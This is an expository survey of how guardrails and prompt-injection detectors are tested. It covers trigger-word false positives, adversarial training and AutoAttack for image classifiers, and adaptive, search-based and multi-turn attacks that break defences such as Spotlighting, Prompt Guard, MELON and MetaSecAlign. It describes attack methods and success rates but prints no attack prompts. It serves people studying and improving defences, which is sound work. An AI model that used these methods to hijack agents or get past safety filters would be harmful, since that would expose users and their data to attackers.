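Part of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's low score comes from the form of its responses rather than a failure to recognise attacks. Young counted it as correct on only 49.9% of the harmful prompts, although it explicitly allowed only 12.5%. On the rest, it presumably gave responses that Young's program could not read as a verdict. In 11.1% of cases, the guardrail began to answer the prompt as if it were a chatbot. Whether such a response stops an attack depends on how the surrounding product handles an answer that is neither "safe" nor "unsafe".

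### Alarming words in harmless text

Some words are more common in attacks than elsewhere. Many prompt injections tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, so a detector can do well on a catalogue of known attacks by reacting to the word "ignore". Such a detector may also block harmless messages that contain the word.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a dataset called NotInject to measure these false positives. They ranked words by frequency in separate collections of attacks and harmless prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, which left 113. Li and Liu then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these trigger words, and checked them all by hand. The other columns in the table show results on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks.

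| Detector | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard correctly passed only three of the 339 NotInject sentences. Trigger words cannot fully explain this, because it also flagged nearly three-quarters of ordinary harmless prompts. The results for ProtectAI's detector are better evidence of a trigger-word effect, since its false positive rate was about three times as high on NotInject as on ordinary prompts. Trigger words had little effect on Llama Guard 3, but it also caught few attacks. Meta designed it to recognise harmful content, and an instruction to change the subject of an email summary may contain nothing harmful.

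Training a detector on more attacks can make it flag more harmless inputs. Li and Liu added 435 attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets to their detector's training data. The share of attacks it caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but its false positive rate on NotInject also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%.

Li and Liu then looked for the words that caused the false positives by running the detector on each item in its vocabulary separately. A single word is very unlikely to be an attack, so any word the detector flagged was a sign of bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from combinations of these words, added them to the training data and retrained the detector. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences in much the same way. The detector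 could have learned to recognise that kind of sentence as harmless, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real messages.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained their own detectors and tested them on two sets of harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). One set had 600 prompts written for the test, and the other had 872 from public collections of instructions and conversations. They then added harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data. This almost eliminated false positives on the specially written set, but many remained on the public set however many prompts they added. They did not test whether adding prompts more like the public ones would help.

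Before this extra training, the best of their detectors looked excellent by the usual measure, F1, which combines the share of attacks caught (recall) with the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's F1 was 0.988 on familiar data, where it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts because they are difficult, so 31% is not an estimate of how often the detector would block ordinary customers, though it is more relevant to a software company whose customers often ask about security.

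Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. In one training run, the detector was confidently wrong about 32% or so of all 1,472 difficult harmless prompts, giving them scores of at least 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three kinds of detector, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest average false positive rate at that F1 was 22.6%.

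A fixed list of suspicious words and patterns did even worse. It caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test and raised no false alarms there, but it flagged 22.9% of the difficult harmless prompts. For a company whose customers talk about security, such a list could block a larger share of harmless questions than of attacks.

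## Image classifiers: defences tested on attacks they were not built for

Researchers were studying unfamiliar attacks on image classifiers years before chatbots had guardrails. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as "dog" or "stop sign". An attacker can often change the category it assigns by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. Because a computer can measure exactly how much a picture has changed, researchers can train a classifier against one defined set of changes, test it on another, and see how much protection is left.

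### How much an attacker may change

A computer stores the brightness of a grey pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and a coloured pixel as three such numbers. There are two common ways to measure a change, or perturbation. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here are two ways of changing a picture that has only four grey pixels:

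| Changes to the four pixels | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 8 | √(64 + 64 + 64 + 64) = 16 |
| +16, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | √256 = 16 |

An L∞ limit of 8 allows the first change but not the second, while an L2 limit of 16 allows both. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so they write an L∞ limit of 8 as 8/255. This is the standard L∞ limit for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories.

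Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may make any change within the limit. It is the nearest equivalent to a block rate, although pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack also lower it. Testers can only report the share that the classifier got right under the attacks they tried, so a weak attack makes it look more robust than it is.

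### Training against the current classifier

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on perturbed pictures with the correct labels. It tries to solve this problem:

min over f of (1/n) Σ [ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) ]

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is one of n training pictures and yᵢ is its correct label. S(xᵢ) is the set of all versions of the picture within the limit, and the loss ℓ is high when the classifier is wrong. The "max" finds the most damaging version of each picture, and the "min" adjusts the classifier to reduce the damage. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large neural network, so developers approximate it:

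1. Take a batch of training pictures and start from a small random perturbation of each.
2. Use the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to take a small step that makes the current classifier do worse. If the step goes past the limit, move back to the nearest allowed picture.
3. Repeat step 2 several times. This search is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.
4. Update the classifier on the perturbed pictures, then start again with a new batch and the updated classifier.

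Repeating the search for perturbations each time the classifier is updated finds some of its new weaknesses while training can still fix them. Computing the perturbations once and adding the results to the training data takes less computation, and is similar to how a developer might train a guardrail on an attack catalogue. But those perturbations fool the classifier as it was before training. Once it has learned to resist them, other perturbations within the same limit may still work, and the training data contains none of them.

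The search for attacks during training also has to be strong enough. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several fast forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, including R-FGSM, which searches with a single large step instead of many small ones. Under a strong test, R-FGSM's robust accuracy was 43.2% with a perturbation limit of 8/255, but zero with a limit of 12/255. The classifier can learn to resist one-step attacks without becoming robust to stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. N-FGSM, a similar method that adds more random noise, still had a robust accuracy of 30.3% at 12/255, so a carefully chosen single step can be enough.

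### Defences that failed on re-examination

Many other defences looked effective until someone designed attacks against them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten proposals for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all of them by writing new loss functions, which changed the attack's objective. An attack designed only to fool the classifier may leave traces that a detector can recognise, but one designed to fool the detector as well can avoid leaving them.

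The following year, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine of the 13 defence papers from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. These were the nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but did not offer a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They reduced the accuracy of six of these seven defences to about 0% and partly broke the other, while staying within the limit each paper had set on the attacker.

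In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 newer defences whose designers had tried to attack them before publishing, and still broke them with new adaptive attacks. How much an adaptive test reveals therefore depends on who designs it, and a defence's designers have little incentive to break their own work. Carlini and Tramèr later helped break language-model defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

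### Why a weak attack can report false robustness

Obfuscated gradients are a form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the classifier's mistakes in place. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying an image. A pixel value of 108 becomes 96, and if an attacker raises it to 109, it still becomes 96, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. The same is true of almost every tiny change, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A tester could easily conclude that the classifier is robust.

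But raising the same pixel by 5, to 113, makes it round to 128, so an attacker limited to changes of 8 can change what the classifier receives by 32. An attack that does not depend on the exact gradient can exploit jumps like this, for example by estimating a useful direction from a smoother model, or by trying changes and keeping the ones that help.

Masking can also arise by accident, as when one-step training goes wrong. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated check that flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. With so few cases, the paper's confidence interval for the detection rate goes down to 64%. A tester would still need to try attacks that don't use gradients.

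### A standard test

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 so that testers would not have to choose and tune an attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, so it may succeed where masked gradients stop the others.

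The stronger test can change the ranking as well as the scores. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares AutoAttack with a 100-step PGD attack on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 11 of the classifiers, robust accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. One classifier fell from 48.4% to 42.4% and another from 46.0% to 43.1%, so the one that looked better under PGD finished slightly behind. (The test used only 1,000 pictures, so the final difference between them could be chance.)

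*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The leaderboard excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, because a standard attack would overstate their robustness. It also accepts results from outside attacks that are more successful than AutoAttack. A classifier's robust accuracy can be almost the same under AutoAttack as under its designers' own attack. In an early version of the leaderboard, the top classifier, from October 2020, had a robust accuracy of 65.87% under its designers' attack and 65.88% under AutoAttack, a difference of one picture out of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10's test set.

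AutoAttack falls between the static and adaptive evaluations described earlier. It computes new perturbations for every classifier, so a developer can't pass by training on a published set of them. But it always uses the same four attacks, and no one studies the particular defence to find its weak point. AutoAttack works best on ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, which have no unusual features that interfere with the attacks.

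AutoAttack was still the usual test in 2026. *Time-Efficient Evaluation* calls it the most reliable so far, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool. Scores have risen slowly. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained classifiers in four RobustBench categories. The best of the 98 in the main CIFAR-10 category had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, about nine points higher than the leader in October 2020. It classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, but an attacker could still fool it on about a fifth of those. The newest entries in that category were from 2024.

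Making classifiers robust also makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel found that adversarially trained classifiers were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, than ordinary classifiers with the same or a similar design. This loss of accuracy is comparable to a guardrail's false positives, because both affect users even when nobody is attacking.

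### Training on one attack and testing on others

All the scores in RobustBench's main category assume that the attacker stays within the L∞ limit that most of the classifiers were trained on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, asked what happens when he doesn't. They trained 48 classifiers on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, using eight attacks. Then they measured each classifier's robustness to six attacks, excluding L∞ and L2:

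- L1, another mathematical limit, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- Elastic, which warps the picture.
- JPEG, which alters the picture in the compressed form used by JPEG files.
- Fog and Snow, which cover parts of the picture with simulated weather.
- Gabor, which adds a striped or textured pattern.

The attack adjusts the fog or snowflakes to cause a mistake, so they are much harder to withstand than the random fog or snow of ordinary bad weather.

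Some attacks do more damage than others, so Kang and colleagues compared each classifier's accuracy under an attack with that of classifiers trained specifically against it. They added up the classifier's accuracy at six strengths of the attack, divided by the best total that specialised training achieved, and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as those trained for the attack. The last column gives the average score over the six attacks.

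| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against L∞ | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best limit | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

At first, training against L∞ improved both scores, but beyond a limit of 8 they diverged. A developer choosing by L∞ score would pick the classifier trained with a limit of 16, although the one trained with a limit of 4 did better against the other attacks and on unaltered pictures. Here the familiar test overstates robustness and also leads the developer to choose the wrong classifier.

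The table also shows that every version of adversarial training beat ordinary training on attacks left out of its training. L2 training worked best, and Kang and colleagues found that it helped substantially against every attack except Fog. One of the six attacks, L1, is closely related to L2, so it was a fairly easy test of transfer. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice as much computation and raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, a gentler method that trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a standard classifier's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

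A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, which also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. The main score is a classifier's average accuracy on eight of the attacks, at a strength where people in a separate study could still recognise the images. An undefended ResNet-50, a common type of classifier, scored 1.6%. After L∞ training, its accuracy was 38.9% against L∞ attacks but only 10.0% against the eight unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy on these eight ranged from 23.9% when the attack overlaid a pattern like wood grain to 0.7% when it overlaid coloured shapes. L2 training did better again, at 13.9%.

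Some classifiers with no adversarial training did as well or better against the unfamiliar attacks. A version of ConvNeXt-V2, a newer design, is about the size of ResNet-50 and scored 9.8%, almost the same as the L∞-trained ResNet-50. It also got 83.0% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 54.5% for the ResNet-50. A larger ConvNeXt-V2 scored 19.2% against the unfamiliar attacks but had zero robust accuracy against L∞ attacks, so a buyer who looked only at the L∞ test would have rejected it.

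Kaufmann and colleagues also tried to make robustness transfer better to unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10, combining L∞ training with PixMix, which blends training pictures with other patterns, raised the score on those attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%. They report a larger gain, from 21.4% to 51.1%, for a method that generates varied perturbations during training. But elsewhere they give a score of 45.8% for an L2-trained network that appears to have the same design. Compared with that network, the gain would be about five points.

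### What a guarantee would depend on

These experiments measure transfer for particular attacks, so they can't tell a developer what to expect from the next one. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, tried to work out when robustness should transfer. They call the set of changes used in training the source, S, and the set available to the real attacker the target, T. The expected loss under a set N is:

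L_N(f) = average over pictures of [ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

If the source contains everything in the target, the developer is safe because L_T can't be higher than L_S. The worst change in the larger set is at least as bad as the worst change in the smaller one. Dai and colleagues call an attack unforeseen when the target contains everything in the source and more. L_T is then at least as high as L_S, and the developer needs to know how much higher it is.

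Their answer depends on the features h(x), the numbers that the network computes from a picture before its final decision. If an attacker can change these numbers a lot, he can probably change the decision. Dai and colleagues define "variation" as the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

V(h, N) = average over pictures of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

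They then prove that:

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

The constants ρ and σ limit how sharply the loss and the final decision can respond to a change in the features. The developer doesn't know T, so can't measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an "expansion function" s exists, which turns the variation under the source into an upper limit on the variation under the target. For example, if ρ × σ is 1, the source variation is 0.2 and s triples it, the loss under the new attack is at most 0.6 higher. Halving the source variation would halve that limit.

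The bound therefore depends on whether such a function exists. It does if the source and target are the same, and Dai and colleagues prove that it does for simple linear features when both attacks have limits like L∞ and L2. It need not exist if the developer trains only on unaltered pictures, because the source variation is then always zero and gives no information about how the features respond to an attack. The question is open for neural networks. Dai and colleagues measured variation in hundreds of saved versions of a network and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope limited the target variation in each comparison. Those comparisons involved only L∞ and L2, so they are weak evidence about fog or warping. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

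### What the regulariser gained

The theory does suggest a way to train. Dai and colleagues added a penalty, or regulariser, to adversarial training:

λ × max over x′, x″ in S(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

This discourages the network from giving very different features to two allowed versions of the same picture, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows their results for a small network on CIFAR-10, trained with an L∞ limit of 8/255. From the third row down, the attacker could use whichever of the training attack and the new attack worked on each picture.

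| Test | Ordinary adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| L∞, 8/255 (used in training) | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| Also L∞, 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| Also L2, limit 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Also small warps | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Also recolouring | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| Any of these | 2.5% | 12.6% |

The ordinary version's robust accuracy fell from 47.5% to 2.5% when the attacker could choose among methods, although no single method reduced it below 4.4%. The penalty raised the 2.5% to 12.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about ten percentage points. A developer who expects few attacks may reasonably decide not to use it.

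How well L∞ training transfers depends heavily on the new attack. It carried over completely to recolouring, which did no additional damage. It gave almost no protection against warping, which moves the edges of objects and can change individual pixel values by far more than 8.

Some apparent failures of transfer are due more to an attack's strength than to its type. Dai and colleagues also trained a network with an L2 limit of 0.5 and tested it with an L∞ limit of 12/255. Its robust accuracy fell from 66.7% to 6.4%. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and changing them all by 12/255 gives an L2 distance of about 2.6, five times the training limit. A stronger L2 attack might have reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

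### Training on what people notice

Training on a broader set of changes can also prepare a classifier for unfamiliar attacks. Perceptual adversarial training, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2021, limits the attacker by an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. The estimate comes from the internal features of a neural network. Pictures that look similar to a person can differ greatly in pixel values, so this limit allows many warps and colour changes that an L∞ limit excludes.

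In Dai and colleagues' comparison, adding the penalty to a perceptually trained network raised its robust accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% when the attacker could choose between L∞, L2, warping and recolouring. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only 1.5 points, from 86.6%, but its robust accuracy against L∞ alone fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. A network trained without the penalty and with a perceptual limit twice as large had a robust accuracy of 27.8% against the same choice of attacks, but was only 71.6% accurate on unaltered pictures.

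Dai and colleagues point out that the perceptual attack was stronger than the attacks in Laidlaw's test and overlapped with many of them. The test attacks were therefore not entirely new to the model, and the result partly shows the benefit of broader training. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a harder test, using their own attacks on 100 ImageNet categories. Perceptual training scored 26.2% without the penalty and 29.5% with it, compared with 22.6% for the best L∞ or L2 training. Some robustness did transfer to the new attacks, but most of the attacks still succeeded.

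### From pictures to prompts

For images, "robust" can have an exact meaning because a developer can set a limit on the changes an attacker may make. Some defences come with a proof that no change within that limit will alter the classifier's answer. Text has no comparable limit. Replacing one letter turns "the shop is now open" into "the shop is not open", while the bookshop's customers can ask for the same ending in messages that share almost no words. A guardrail needs to treat those messages alike, but a limit on the number of changed letters would exclude them and allow the one-letter change that reverses the meaning.

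Developers can still define a narrow set of prompts, such as every prompt made by adding up to 20 words to a known request, and train a guardrail against the worst ones they find in it. But a good result would apply only to that set, just as an L∞ score applies only to L∞. Dai and colleagues' one unconditional guarantee is that training on a larger set protects against a smaller one. That helps only if someone can define a set that includes the attacks people will actually use.

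Searching for the worst prompt is also harder than searching for the worst picture. A tester can brighten a pixel slightly and use the gradient to tell whether that helps the attack, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. A tester who runs an image-style search on text may therefore find few successful attacks because the search is poor, and the guardrail would then look robust when it isn't, as happens with gradient masking.

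The image results may understate how robust guardrails are, for two reasons. Most of these tests give the attacker full access to the classifier, whereas someone attacking a chatbot usually sees only its replies. An image classifier also has to put every picture in a category, while a guardrail can reject strange-looking text, as long as few honest customers write that way. Neither advantage helps much against an attacker who uses ordinary language and can keep trying.

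## Attacks designed against a particular language-model defence

Adaptive attacks on language models depend more on trial and error than attacks on image classifiers do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences by repeating four steps:

1. Propose one or more new prompts.
2. Score each prompt by trying it on the defended system and judging how close it came to the attacker's goal.
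3. Select the most promising prompts.
4. Update the method in light of the results, and go back to step 1.

A customer who keeps rewording her request to the bookshop's chatbot is searching for a wording that works. A program can do the same hundreds of times, but it needs scores that show how close each failed prompt came. If every failure scores zero, the program can only try changes at random.

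Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways. The first, a gradient method that needs access to the model's internals, proved unreliable on text, and they used it on only one defence. For the second, reinforcement learning, they gave an attacking model the part of each paper that explains how the defence works, then trained it on its own scores. In the third, their search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10. The fourth was an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

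### Twelve defences

The defences fall into four groups:

- Prompting. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model knows not to follow instructions in it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- Training on examples of attacks. The defences are Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
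- Filters. These are Protect AI's detector, a newer version of Meta's Prompt Guard, a detector called PIGuard, and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret knowledge. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret phrase to repeat and rejects any text that stops it from doing so. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can see everything inside the model, those who see only the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the final output. In their tests on filters, the search attack received the filter's verdict and confidence score. They also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much computing power it takes to break.

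They tested eight of the defences on 80 prompt injection scenarios from AgentDojo. Each pair of figures in the table gives the ASR for a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo, then the ASR for the search attack, which could make up to 800 queries per scenario. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist injections, so the table lists it as a model rather than in its own row. The last column is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

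| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% | 39% |
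| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the attack success rate (ASR) against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as rising from as low as 1% to over 95%. But the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which had a static ASR of only 5% on its own. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed template. The rise for MetaSecAlign itself is more striking, from the 2% its developers reported on AgentDojo to 96% under the search attack.

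The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so its 0% success rates with defences added are not evidence that any of them worked. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no added defence and in 47% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting may have provided some protection. This is uncertain because Nasr and colleagues ran only one search per scenario and found that results varied a lot between runs. They expect that a larger budget would raise the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

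PIGuard resisted the search attack best on two of the three models, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. A filter that interrupts so much legitimate work will also stop some attacks by accident. Prompt Guard had little effect on either Gemini's ordinary work or the attacks.

The other four defences did no better against reinforcement-learning attacks. These succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. To test Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues tried to make a model do a different task from the one it was given. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

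### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search attack had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

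A defence that somebody eventually beats may still stop most attempts. In one of the competition's challenges, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it. That reduction is useful to a company that expects only a few unskilled attackers.

However, these submission rates are not reliable enough to rank the defences. In another challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.8% against the same model with Prompt Guard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants could submit as often as they liked, so the rates depend heavily on who kept trying and how skilled they were.

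### A government test of agent hijacking

Static tests can also overstate the robustness of a model with no added defence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. That model had been among the most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

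Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote the new attacks using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, and CAISI measured their success rate on other office tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments. They were therefore adapted to the model but not to the task. A real attacker could practise on his own copy of an agent without knowing exactly what his victim will ask it to do.

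CAISI also tested repeated attacks, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to holding a user's files to ransom. The average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. CAISI did not improve the attacks between attempts, so the increase came from randomness in the model's responses. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success each time, almost all of them would succeed within 25 attempts. The 80% rate suggests that some attacks rarely or never worked.

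### What changes when the attacker knows the defence

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, gave the attacker full access to both the agent and its defence. They tested eight defences on 100 injection scenarios, using agents based on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences. Plainly worded injections succeeded only 9% of the time against the Llama agent with no defence.

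One of the eight defences, a detector from Protect AI, flagged 61% of the plain injections. After Zhan and colleagues added text optimised to fool both the agent and the detector, it flagged 1% of the attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

That comparison changes several things at once, because the plain injections contained no optimised text. For two other defences, Zhan and colleagues compared text optimised against an undefended agent with text optimised against the defence. One was a likelihood filter, like the one Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. The other was paraphrasing, in which a language model rewords incoming text before the agent reads it. This tends to scramble optimised strings.

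| Defence | Agent | ASR, text optimised without the defence | ASR, text optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Likelihood filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

A developer who tested the paraphrasing defence on the Llama agent with a standard optimised attack would have measured an attack success rate of 8%. Using an optimiser therefore doesn't make a test adaptive unless the tester also optimises the attack against the defence.

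### Learning from failed attempts

The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) had much less access. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, such as trying to get a coding assistant to reveal another user's password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the replies and whether each attempt had succeeded. The defender started afresh each round.

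In the first round, attacks succeeded against the three defending models between 0% and 1% of the time. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded between 7.9% and 16.8% of the time, and the rate was still rising. (Jain and colleagues' ICML conference abstract gives 8.3% to 19.0%, from an earlier version of the analysis.) The starting rate was low partly because Jain and colleagues had revised their scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, so the size of the increase may not carry over to other tasks.

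More rounds give an attacker more chances as well as more information. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues ran 36 contests in which the attacker could see its earlier attempts and 36 in which it could not, each limited to 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded in 13 contests with its history and in none without it. The experiment was small and covered three scenarios, and zero successes in 36 is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

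Successful attacks were also specific to their targets. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful message sequences unchanged. The sequences worked 67.2% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% of the time against the other two. A catalogue of attacks developed on one model could therefore make another look much safer than it is. Transfer rates also depended on the direction. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 worked in 26 of 36 trials on Gemini, while those developed against Gemini worked in only 6 of 114 trials on GPT-5.4.

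An adaptive test can also show that a defence helps. In a separate experiment with six scenarios, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to distrust later text that contradicted its original material. Although the attacker could adapt to the change, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios where the attacker falsely claimed authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In the password scenario, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both with and without the added paragraph.

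Jain and colleagues also report that their attacks had little in common with those in six existing collections, with average cosine similarities of 0.02 to 0.14. This is only weak evidence that the attacks used new techniques, because texts about different subjects usually have low similarity even if they use the same technique. The sampling script also took only the attackers' opening messages, which hardly ever succeeded.

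### Single prompts and conversations

In May 2026, the network equipment company Cisco published a larger comparison of one-shot attacks with attacks that develop over a conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. They tested the models without the filters or system prompts that a finished product might have. These are some of the results:

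| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

A buyer who looked only at single prompts would choose GPT-5.4 over Nova 2 Lite, but Nova 2 Lite did better in conversations. All three Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts. That would be impossible if every conversation had opened with one of the single prompts and counted as a successful attack whenever any reply did. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of turns, so the gaps can't be attributed to persistence alone.

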